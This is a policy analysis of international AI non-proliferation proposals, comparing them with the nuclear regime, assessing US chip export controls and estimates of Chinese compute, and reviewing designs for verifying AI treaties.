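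Every laboratory with a copy of a model would need good security, since a thief would choose the worst-protected laboratory. The member states would also have to agree on which models nobody may publish. If a company in one state released such a model's weights openly, the release would defeat the other states' precautions, and no one could reverse it.

O'Keefe suggests testing models for specific dangerous abilities before deployment and leaving models that lack them to national governments. That would keep most AI outside the club's rules and reduce the burden on ordinary users. But as with tests by treaty inspectors, a low score would not be very strong evidence that a model was harmless.

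### Rules and penalties among members

Under Chips for Peace, an international body would set safety standards that each member government would write into its own law. Its experts would inspect members' compliance, and members would also review one another. O'Keefe borrows this arrangement partly from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The task force started small, within the G7 group of rich democracies, and has grown to 40 members.

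The arrangement depends on governments regulating companies in good faith. O'Keefe acknowledges that this becomes harder if governments develop frontier AI themselves, or protect companies they consider important to national security. A defence ministry is unlikely to welcome foreign reviewers, and the club would then face the same problems as a treaty on military AI.

Members could also help each other with safety, but even that requires trust. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding on American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. Ding found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required close technical cooperation, which risked exposing each side's sensitive information. Rival AI developers would probably have the same worry about sharing methods for controlling their most advanced models.

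Hendrycks and colleagues rely on threats instead. A state that tried to dominate through AI could expect its rivals to covertly interfere with its training runs or physically damage its data centres. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that this threat isn't credible, partly because the United States and China are limited in what they could hit without nuclear weapons. Even if sabotage worked, each government would have to judge when a rival's project had become dangerous enough to attack, and a mistake could start a war. The threat might deter an obvious attempt at dominance, but it is a poor way to enforce ordinary safety standards.

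The main penalty in O'Keefe's proposal is expulsion, which would cut a violator off from frontier chips and software. This could work well against a country that imports everything, but less well against one that had already received what it needed, because its chips and copied weights would keep working after expulsion. He therefore wants any shared benefits to remain safe even if the recipient defects. The expiring licences described earlier might achieve this for chips, but the recipient would then depend permanently on whoever renewed the licences.

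Expulsion is also a much weaker threat against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. Its allies could retaliate by withholding chip-making machines, memory or finished chips, but this would badly hurt them too. A club could discipline its small members more easily than its founders, although rivalry between the founders may be the greater danger.

### International monopoly as an alternative

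If the few states with advanced AI kept taking risks, non-proliferation would not be enough. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider verifiable limits, for which they find no clear precedent among great powers, and an international monopoly. Under a monopoly, a single body would develop the most advanced AI on behalf of its member states, which would give up the ability to do so themselves. The body would have less reason to rush because it would have no rivals.

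The body would have to control something every competitor needed to preserve its monopoly. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed controlling all uranium and thorium, including the mines. An AI body might control the supply of advanced chips and keep its training methods secret. States could still write code and analyse data, as long as nobody could build the most powerful systems without the body's involvement.

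Monitoring would be simpler than under a cap on training, because any large cluster of advanced chips outside the monopoly would be a violation and inspectors wouldn't need to know what the chips were computing. If the body had a big enough lead, competitors might not try to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues speculate that the United States and the European Union could together get so far ahead that no other great power could hope to catch them. But they admit that a monopoly on the most advanced systems would not be enough if fairly modest AI could help someone make a biological weapon.

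A group of states could capture the monopoly and exclude the rest, or the organisation might seek power for itself. As a safeguard, engineers might design the system so that a training run couldn't start unless several major powers had used their cryptographic keys. The organisation could also put its data centres where any major power could destroy them. This option is cheap and easy to understand, but it would give each of those powers a veto backed by force.

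### Why did the NPT succeed where the Baruch Plan failed?

The United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations in 1946. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes it as the first formal American proposal for international control of nuclear energy. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to lead the negotiations, adapted the Acheson-Lilienthal proposal and added a rule that no state could veto punishment for a violation. Under the plan, the United States would dispose of its bombs only after the system of control was in place, but the Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first.

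According to Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, as summarised by Hatz, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to preserve American nuclear dominance. They say the NPT became possible two decades later, after both superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in preventing further spread. They conclude that a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable situation would look like and how collective restraint would benefit them.

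By the 1960s the shared interest was fairly clear. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts a forecast by the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973. He named China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel, and expected the cost of the weapons to fall sharply. The superpowers began serious negotiations in Geneva in 1965 and had a treaty three years later. Of the eight states, only China, India, South Africa and Israel eventually built nuclear weapons.

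The explanation is plausible, but the two proposals also placed different requirements on the superpowers. The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to forgo nuclear weapons before it had any, under a system designed by the United States, the only country that had them. The NPT let both countries keep their arsenals, and it may have succeeded partly because it required so little of the states whose support mattered most.

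Cold War tensions, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics also weakened support for international control in 1946, according to Hatz's account of *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a GovAI study by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe. The study finds that radical proposals can attract broad support, but that this support may be fragile and cynical. For example, a government might endorse a monopoly on AI because it expected someone else to reject it.

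For AI, the comparison suggests that China would be more likely to accept NPT+ as an established member than as a country the club was trying to hold back. China would have even more reason to distrust a monopoly that began with a large American lead. Boudreaux and colleagues may be right that the powers need a clearer idea of what each would gain from restraint. But nobody knows whether the powers would become mutually vulnerable before one of them gained a decisive advantage, and if they wait for that, they could lose the chance to agree.

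### Would hosted access satisfy the states left out?

Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that NPT+ would probably divide the world into "haves" and "have-nots". Critics have long said the same of the nuclear regime, which India's government called "nuclear apartheid". Excluded states would give up more under NPT+ than they do under the nuclear regime, because most countries have little use for a nuclear weapon but nearly all could use advanced AI in their schools, hospitals and businesses.

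In return for promising not to acquire nuclear weapons, states that joined the NPT could get help with civilian nuclear energy, and they knew that neighbours who joined had made the same promise. The nuclear powers also committed to negotiate towards disarmament. They haven't disarmed, but the commitment at least implied that their privilege was temporary. NPT+ has no equivalent, so excluded states might reasonably ask whether their position would ever change.

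Hosted services are the most practical form of compensation. A hospital can use a model to translate its records or help read scans without having the model's weights. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommends giving other countries access to useful AI applications so that they have less reason to build their own frontier computing. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite theoretical work in which some weaker states drop out of a race for advanced AI if they are formally guaranteed a share of the benefits.

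The club would also keep more control than if it exported chips. A provider could check who its customers were and refuse dangerous requests. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the way companies that make DNA to order can screen for known pathogens. Customers could still disguise their requests or use the answers to train their own models, but a provider could at least suspend their accounts.

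That same power would worry the customer. Before its 1979 revolution, Iran invested in Eurodif, a uranium-enrichment plant in France, but it never received the fuel it expected. Iranian officials later cited the episode as a reason to enrich uranium at home. A country that ran its hospitals and tax system on a foreign model would take a similar risk, and an interruption could do damage much faster than a missed delivery of reactor fuel.

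The club could reduce this risk by putting some computing capacity under international control, to run approved models if a provider withdrew. The IAEA keeps a similar reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members that lose their normal supply for political reasons. Excluded states could also buy from several rival club members, or keep their own copies of models that the club considered safe. These measures would protect essential services, though they might not give customers access to the newest models.

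They also wouldn't help much with defence. Few governments would send military secrets to a model on a foreign company's computers, and the club would be unlikely to want to provide one for weapons research. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that excluded states may need security guarantees as well as economic benefits. Such guarantees made it easier for countries like West Germany and Japan to do without nuclear weapons, but a state without a powerful ally would have less reason to trust a guarantee.

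O'Keefe argues that recipients should have a leading role in deciding what they receive, and that each will want something different. He notes that some developing countries feel the IAEA's aid programmes have fallen short of their promises. China might also offer technology with fewer conditions, which could undermine the club if China were not a member. If it were, its companies could still compete with American ones to provide better and cheaper hosted services, which would benefit customers without spreading the weights.

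Hosted access would therefore answer much of the economic objection but leave the excluded states dependent on others, with little say over the technology. Many might accept that, as most states accept the nuclear regime. States with the money and ambition to build their own systems would be harder to persuade. For the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, CNAS recommends partnerships on secure data centres, with safeguards to stop them overtaking the United States in computing. That would give them more than an API but less than full membership, and they might not be content with it for long.

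## Have chip restrictions kept advanced AI within a few states?

American export controls on AI chips are the closest thing to a real test of limited proliferation. They have probably left China with less computing power than it would otherwise have. But Chinese developers still release models only months behind the leading American ones, and anyone can download some of the best Chinese models.

The policy differs from NPT+. The United States wrote the rules alone and aimed them mainly at China, its strongest rival, which a club of leading states might have to admit. No group of states has agreed on who should have advanced AI, how the holders may use it, or what the rest should get in return. Even if the controls fail to hold back China, a club that included China might keep AI from smaller states, which have less money and fewer engineers.

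### Export rules from 2022 to early 2026

The first rules, in October 2022, restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) called them "at present, unilateral". It predicted that their long-term effect would depend on whether Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the European Union adopted similar rules.

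The 2022 rule applied to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling versions with slower links in China. In October 2023 BIS therefore replaced the link-speed criterion with performance density, roughly computing power per unit of chip area. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to prevent resale, and seemed to be bringing its equipment controls into line with Japanese and Dutch ones.

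BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gave two reasons for the controls. One was to limit the development of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. The other was to keep the United States' lead in technology, which BIS said national security requires. These reasons can lead to different policies, because a country can stay ahead while the technology spreads to everyone else.

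In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chip-making equipment. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) says the aim was to impair China's own chip production.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to dividing the whole world into countries with advanced chips and countries without them. The United States and 18 close partners could have bought chips fairly freely, countries under an American arms embargo could have bought almost none, and the rest would have had quotas. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the standard national quota as 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), or about 50,000 advanced chips. A government could have doubled its quota by giving Washington certain assurances. BIS's *Framework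 for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also introduced a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers don't publish the weights).

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. With 50,000 H100s, a country could complete the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run from the earlier examples in about 290 days instead of 100. The quota would have slowed a frontier project, but a determined government could still have attempted one.

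The chip industry objected that the rule imposed quotas on ordinary computing products. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained in its comments that the controls applied regardless of the buyer's purpose or the cluster's size (SIA, 2025). American allies also protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

The United States then tightened its chip restrictions on China before loosening them. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes the tightening in April 2025, which stopped sales of Nvidia's H20. The administration let those sales resume that summer. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) went further and made it possible for China to buy chips in the class of the H200, a version of the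 H100 with more and faster memory. BIS would now judge each licence application on its merits instead of presuming that it would refuse.

The conditions in the Federal Register include capping shipments of each product to China at 50 per cent of what American customers receive. Buyers must also screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Because the cap is relative, it protects the American lead without setting a fixed limit on what China can build. If Nvidia shipped 290,000 H200s to American customers, it could ship 145,000 to China. An H200 computes as fast as an H100, so 145,000 would be enough for the 100-day run.

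The administration has also considered using chips as a bargaining tool. Gamereactor's *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips* relays a Reuters report of a draft under which foreign buyers of 200,000 or more chips would have to admit export-control officers and either invest in American AI data centres or provide security guarantees. Unlike NPT+, which would offer benefits to states that go without the technology, the draft would have set conditions on states that receive it.

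### Can China rent what it can't buy?

The rules limited where companies could send chips, but Chinese companies could still use those chips over the internet. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that demand for the most advanced chips fell in China and rose in nearby countries, where new data centres rented out computing power to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

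BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to close this route. It requires a licence for anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a foreign data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule covers customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. It also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after buying the chips. Data centres already serving them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

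The threshold is 12 million TPP, which National Law Review converts to 758 H100s. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, that many chips could do about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, roughly an eighth of the estimate for GPT-4. A Chinese company that stayed below the threshold at each site would need about 190 separate data centres for the run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It couldn't avoid the rule by linking them, because BIS adds up the capacity of sites that operate together as one system, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

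Chip sellers now have to find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre won't provide enough information about its users, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a forbidden use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule covers a non-Chinese company that rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

The rule separately requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. This applies whoever uses the chips, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary and meets reporting requirements. Holland & Knight also list a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. BIS threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. These measures are much more selective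 than the Diffusion Rule, which BIS formally withdrew at the same time.

The text has some obvious gaps. Data centres that use the chips only for commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shopper or social media user sees, don't count. The operator has to report this use, but the same chips could also train a language model, and BIS would find it as hard to tell the difference as the inspector in the earlier example. National Law Review also points out that the text doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. A Chinese company could rent chips there, although American authorities could investigate such a data centre much more easily than one abroad.

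The rule may face legal challenges. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS had also supported a bill to give it this authority, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026). Yet BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already banned some of these arrangements. The new rule has been in force for only a few weeks, so the available figures won't reflect any effect it has had.

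### How much computing power does China have?

The most direct estimate comes from Epoch AI, which used customs records and chip production data to work out where new AI hardware went. According to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* (2026), an investor newsletter, Epoch AI found that the United States received about 72 per cent of the computing power supplied between 2022 and June 2026, and China less than 10 per cent. The American share was 60 to 63 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

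These figures count chips by location, so they leave out the ones that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's supply estimate, which includes rented and smuggled chips, is equivalent to about 2.7 million H100s. That would be 18 per cent of the world total of 15 million that The Decoder reported in January 2026, though the total has grown considerably since then.

ChinaTalk checked this figure by estimating how many chips China's AI workloads require. It estimated that serving all of China's AI users would keep 237,000 H100s running continuously. If working chips are busy 55 per cent of the time, China needs about 431,000 for this, and another 128,000 for training. Assuming that only 20 per cent of China's whole stock is in use at any moment, the total is 2.8 million. But ChinaTalk considers anything from 10 to 30 per cent plausible. That range alone puts the total anywhere between 1.9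 million and 5.6 million, so the close match with the supply estimate may be luck.

*China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports a forecast by the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur that China's AI computing power will grow by 88 per cent in 2026, to 2,576 exaflops. An exaflop is 10^18 operations a second, so if the forecast refers to 16-bit operations, the total is equivalent to about 2.6 million H100s. Computing power in the rest of the world is growing faster. Epoch AI estimates that the combined peak speed of all the AI chips ever sold rose 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

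China's own chip production is harder to establish. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He published no method, and his agency had an interest in showing that its controls worked. Even if every chip had matched an H100, 200,000 would have been only slightly more than one 100-day run requires. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading AI chip in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That would put 2025 output at about 300,000, above Kessler's ceiling, but a production plan is also weak evidence of what a factory will deliver.

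### How far behind are Chinese and open-weight models?

Stanford University's AI Index found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026. The News International's *US China AI gap hits near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) also reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the leading American system in February 2025.

The percentage is misleading, though. It comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, gives the scores as 1,503 and 1,464. Arena's scale has an arbitrary zero, so only the difference between two scores means anything. A difference of 39 points implies that people would prefer the American model's answer in about 56 per cent of comparisons:

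1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

That is a small lead, but everyday users may not notice differences that matter to a government. Heffernan also reports a joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The assessment found that Kimi K3 performed significantly worse than the latest American models on cyber tasks.

A lag in months is easier to interpret. The Institute for Progress puts the American lead at about 6.5 months, according to Heffernan's article on an investment site. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had been seven months behind the frontier on average since 2023. In October 2025, it had estimated that open-weight models were only about three months behind on average. The open-weight lag is probably shorter partly because Meta, an American company, released some of the best open-weight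 models of that period. All these estimates compare released models, and a company may have a stronger one that it hasn't released.

The Institute for Progress also estimated how much of the lead comes from computing power. It credits the United States with about 16 times as much training compute as China, which by itself should be worth about 13 months. To see what this implies, suppose that "effective compute", meaning raw compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, grows by a factor of *g* every year in both countries. A country with *R* times less compute then reaches the leader's current level after this many years:

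log *R* ÷ log *g*

For a 16-fold advantage to be worth 13 months, *g* has to be about 13. If efficiency triples each year, raw compute has to grow a little more than fourfold a year for *g* to reach 13. A follower growing this fast would close the 16-fold gap in about a year if the leader stopped growing.

### What did the controls cause?

Epoch AI's data series begins in 2022, the same year as the controls, so it doesn't allow a clean comparison of before and after. American companies were also spending far more than Chinese ones. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American technology companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, compared with $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. That 7.5 to 1 ratio is close to the American lead in new computing power, so spending alone could account for much of the gap, although Chinese companies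 might have spent more if they could have bought better chips.

The evidence is better that the controls lowered the quality of China's chips. China received about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10 per cent of the computing power, so its average chip was little more than half as powerful as the world average. Companies free to choose would probably not have bought so many weak chips. The growth of data centres in Southeast Asia and the smuggling described earlier also suggest that the controls stopped Chinese companies from doing what they preferred, though both show that companies found ways around the controls.

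The controls on chip-making equipment probably had a larger effect on Chinese production. The oldest is the Netherlands' refusal, since 2019, to let ASML send its most advanced lithography machines to China, which began three years before the first American rule on AI chips. It's therefore difficult to attribute the slow progress of Chinese factories to BIS alone, which supports Mondaq's point that American controls depend on what other suppliers do.

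The controls' effect on models is even harder to isolate. As a rough illustration, suppose that without controls the American advantage in training compute would have been 7.5-fold, in line with spending, instead of 16-fold. By the formula above, the lag would have been between nine and ten months instead of 13, ignoring anything Chinese developers learned from American models. The controls would then have added between three and four months. Spending is a poor proxy for training compute, so the true effect could be considerably larger or smaller. But controls that roughly halve a rival's compute can't delay it for long when everyone's effective compute is growing 13-fold a year.

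American rules also can't explain why so few other countries have frontier developers. According to The News International, American organisations produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese organisations produced 30. BIS never enforced the national quotas in the Diffusion Rule, so most countries faced no strict limit on buying chips. The cost of training and a shortage of experienced researchers are more likely explanations.

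### Four ways around a chip shortage

A developer short of chips can use published or stolen weights instead of training its own model. Chip controls do not stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights, which every country outside a future club could then download. Kimi K3's weights can already be downloaded. The Diffusion Rule's control on weights covered only closed models, and the November rule removed it.

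Developers can also train a model on another model's outputs, a process known as distillation. They send a leading model many questions, discard the bad answers, and train their own model to imitate the rest. This lets them avoid much of the expensive trial and error that produced the leading model. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation cuts the American lead from about 13 months to 6.5. Critics have accused Moonshot of distilling American models and of training on restricted chips in other countries, including Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded.

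Distillation complicates NPT+ because any customer with hosted access can collect a model's answers. Providers can close suspicious accounts, but they will struggle to identify a customer who needs only ordinary answers and spreads the requests over many accounts. Distillation depends on someone else having already built a better model, so it is more useful for catching up than for overtaking.

Rented computing power is still available below the threshold in the November rule, or from providers who don't ask who their customers are.

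Developers can also combine chips at distant sites. Normally, all the chips in a training run exchange data after every small step. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data for a while. The sites then exchange and average their changes, and continue from the same point. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Sending that much data over a connection of 100 gigabits a second takes about 160 seconds. If the sites exchanged data every 38 minutes, as the developers of INTELLECT-1 did, they would spend only about 7 per cent of their time waiting.

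However, the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so it may learn less from the same amount of computing. Nobody has publicly shown that the method works at frontier scale. If it does, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites with as few as 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run. Twenty-nine such sites would hold the 145,000 chips in the example, and each would draw about 7 megawatts, less than satellites can reliably detect. Even with distributed training, a country still has to acquire all the chips.

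### How fast do better algorithms reduce the number of chips?

Efficiency gains make every other route easier. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 2.8-fold a year. Their 95 per cent range for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, implies yearly gains of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about fourfold a year. A sixfold yearly gain is therefore a fast but not absurd assumption.

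If a run needs 145,000 H100s for 100 days now, and efficiency rises by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years a run that produces an equally capable model needs:

145,000 ÷ *r*^*t*

| Yearly efficiency gain | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Power after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 80,600 | 44,800 | 24,900 | 35 MW |
| 3-fold | 48,300 | 16,100 | 5,400 | 7.5 MW |
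| 6-fold | 24,200 | 4,000 | 670 | 0.9 MW |

Within three years at the middle rate, the run falls below the level at which satellites can reliably spot a data centre. At the fastest rate, it also falls below the November rule's threshold in that time, so a Chinese company could legally rent enough chips for it in a single foreign data centre. With threefold gains, falling below that threshold would take a little under five years. The table assumes that everyone still uses H100s, so better chips would reduce the numbers further.

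BIS could keep lowering its threshold, but it would have to deal with many more ordinary customers. A threshold of 5,400 chips would have regulators looking for a fairly common kind of data centre, and with a threshold of 670 they would have to check any company or university that owned about 84 eight-chip servers.

The table may exaggerate how much small developers gain. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tested many of the improvements behind the 2012–2023 estimate and found that much of the measured gain appeared only at large scale. The biggest contribution was the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with compute. They concluded that progress for small models had been much slower than the usual figures imply. A developer with 670 chips therefore may not benefit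 from every improvement made by a company with 100,000.

### Do the leaders stay ahead anyway?

Leaders can use better algorithms too. If a method lets a follower train a model with a third of the compute, a leader with 16 times as many chips can use the same method to train a much better model. The leader also has more chips for the experiments that lead to new methods. In the formula for the lag, faster efficiency gains shorten the follower's delay but never bring it to zero while the leader has more compute.

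Whether this is reassuring depends on what the controls are for. A lead of several months may be valuable if the aim is to stay ahead of a rival's armed forces, even as both sides improve. But staying ahead isn't enough if the aim is to stop anyone else from having a model that could help with a biological weapon, because a follower's model that is capable enough to be dangerous remains so however much better the leader's becomes. The leader might use the time to prepare defences, such as better screening of DNA orders, but going by the table, it would have only a few years.

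Chips also matter after training, because a government that wants AI to work throughout its economy or armed forces has to run a huge number of copies at once. ChinaTalk estimates that serving users takes more than three times as many Chinese chips as training. The newest chips are especially useful for running many copies. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian-language report on Epoch AI's work, describes an index of how many requests chips can handle at once when models act as agents, carrying out long tasks with a lot of material in memory. By this measure, the capacity of all the AI chips sold so far rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, much faster than their peak speed.

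Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about 73 per cent of that capacity but only half of the peak speed. Epoch AI calculates that one of the newest, the GB300, can handle eight times as many requests as an H200, mainly because handling requests depends heavily on memory and on fast links between chips. The index measures potential performance, and a GB300 achieved only about half of its calculated performance in a test with Kimi K3. But if the comparison is even roughly right, selling H200s to China while withholding Blackwell chips would restrict China's large-scale use of AI agents much more than its ability to train a model.

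That is an advantage for the United States in economic or military competition. It is less useful against a terrorist group, which might need only a few copies of a capable model and could run them on a handful of servers.

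## Do hardware controls replace treaty verification or make it possible?

An export control can leave a rival with fewer chips, but it gives the rival no assurance about what the exporting country is building. States that wanted to limit each other's AI would need that assurance, and several designs now provide it by using controls on chips as part of treaty verification.

Verification could also replace some export controls. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that if the United States could verify what foreign owners do with exported chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries. American companies could then sell more chips while the government still prevented the military uses that worry it.

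### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues' working paper for RAND draws on existing literature and 18 expert interviews, and covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that each declared use of the chips was what the operator claimed and followed the rules. They would also have to rule out undeclared uses in both known and hidden data centres.

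The paper proposes six largely independent sources of evidence, which it calls layers:

| Layer | What it would observe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chip | Records of the programs, models and data on the chip | States may not trust the manufacturer, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Nobody has shown how to confirm that the traffic came only from the declared work |
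| Analog sensors | Power use and similar physical measurements | Inspectors need a good estimate of how much power the declared work should take |
| Whistleblower programmes | Whatever employees know | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | People may lie without being caught |
| National intelligence | Human sources, communications and computer systems | Hard for other states to check |

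The network taps and sensors could work together. Suppose a developer declares that 100,000 chips spent a month training a customer-service model. The check might go roughly like this:

1. The developer saves the code, the data and regular snapshots of the weights, and gives the inspectors a hash of each. The hashes stop the developer from changing the record later, but don't reveal what is in it.
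2. Taps on the cables between servers record samples of the traffic.
3. The inspectors choose some moments at random. A small group of computers that both sides have secured loads the snapshot from just before each one, repeats the work, and compares the result with the developer's record.
4. Power meters show how hard the chips worked over the whole month. The inspectors compare this with what the declared training should have needed.

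The third step shows that the declared work happened, and the fourth limits how much other work the chips could have done. The check doesn't need many secured computers. If their chips ran at the same speed as the original ones, 1,000 of them would take about 100 minutes to repeat one minute of the original run, so they could check about 14 minutes of each day's run.

When inspectors repeat a developer's computation, their results may not exactly match even an honest developer's record, because chips round their results and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Inspectors have to allow for these small differences without allowing so much that a developer could hide cheating. A developer might also write code or data designed to pass the check while doing something else, and Baker and colleagues list tests for this as an open research problem.

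The power comparison will also have a margin of error. If it is 5 per cent, the equivalent of 5,000 of the 100,000 chips could be doing undeclared work. At the speed assumed in these examples (4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip), that many chips would need nearly eight years for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but less than six days for one of 10^24. The same instruments could therefore be good enough to verify a high limit but not a low one.

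The paper argues that a full version of each layer could verify compliance by itself. That seems optimistic for the layers that rely on people, since the paper's table describes their effectiveness as unclear. But those layers need little preparation, whereas a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. The paper gives no completion date for that work. It offers a plausible answer to every technical obstacle it identifies, though many have yet to be built or tested.

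### A shared data centre

The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a scheme in which each state would install special-purpose monitoring hardware in its data centres, and the states would jointly set up another data centre with equipment each had verified. This shared facility would analyse sensitive information without revealing it to them.

For example, an operator might send encrypted records of a training run to the shared data centre, where an agreed program would check whether the run had exceeded a limit. The other state would receive only the result. It would still have to know that the program ran the right check and that the records were complete, so the monitoring hardware and the shared facility depend on each other.

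According to the report, states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. It reaches this conclusion under deliberately difficult assumptions: that algorithms may improve quickly, that developers may be able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that armed forces may use AI for secret work that a treaty still has to cover.

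But the estimate depends on that effort, and governments have barely started it. Each government would have to pay for the equipment, let the other examine it, and install it in thousands of buildings, some of which hold military secrets. Five years seems possible if both governments treat the project as urgent, but arms control typically takes much longer.

### A very low limit

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is much stricter. They believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods could cause human extinction, and they want to stop anyone from building it until researchers can make it safe, which could take decades. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

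The upper limit is one five-hundredth of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier examples. It is also below the training compute of some models that anyone can already download. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones at that scale.

Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit in two servers. At the usual speed, they would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and almost five years to reach 10^24, so an owner who stayed within the chip limit would find it very hard to break the ban on training.

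At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the monitored chips. Later, functions built into the chips could reduce the number of inspections and allow a wider range of uses. The agreement would also restrict research on better algorithms, and inspectors would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. These checks would reveal a great deal about a country's scientists as well as its computers.

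Scher and colleagues think the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, because it starts with inspectors and intelligence agencies instead of waiting for new devices. They acknowledge that the political will to adopt it doesn't exist. They also list drawbacks that most governments would find serious, including the loss of useful AI, the end of the American lead, and the risk that verification leaks secrets.

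### Why put the monitor outside the chip?

China's suspicions about the H20 show why a state may not trust a monitoring function inside a rival's chip, and the United States would have the same worry about a Huawei chip. A separate power meter or network tap can be far simpler than an AI chip. It doesn't have to be fast enough to train a model, so engineers could make it with older technology that both countries have, and experts from each side could take samples apart to inspect them.

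Separate equipment would also let each rival supply its own evidence. Both could build their own meters and install them side by side. If the readings disagreed, they would at least know that something was wrong.

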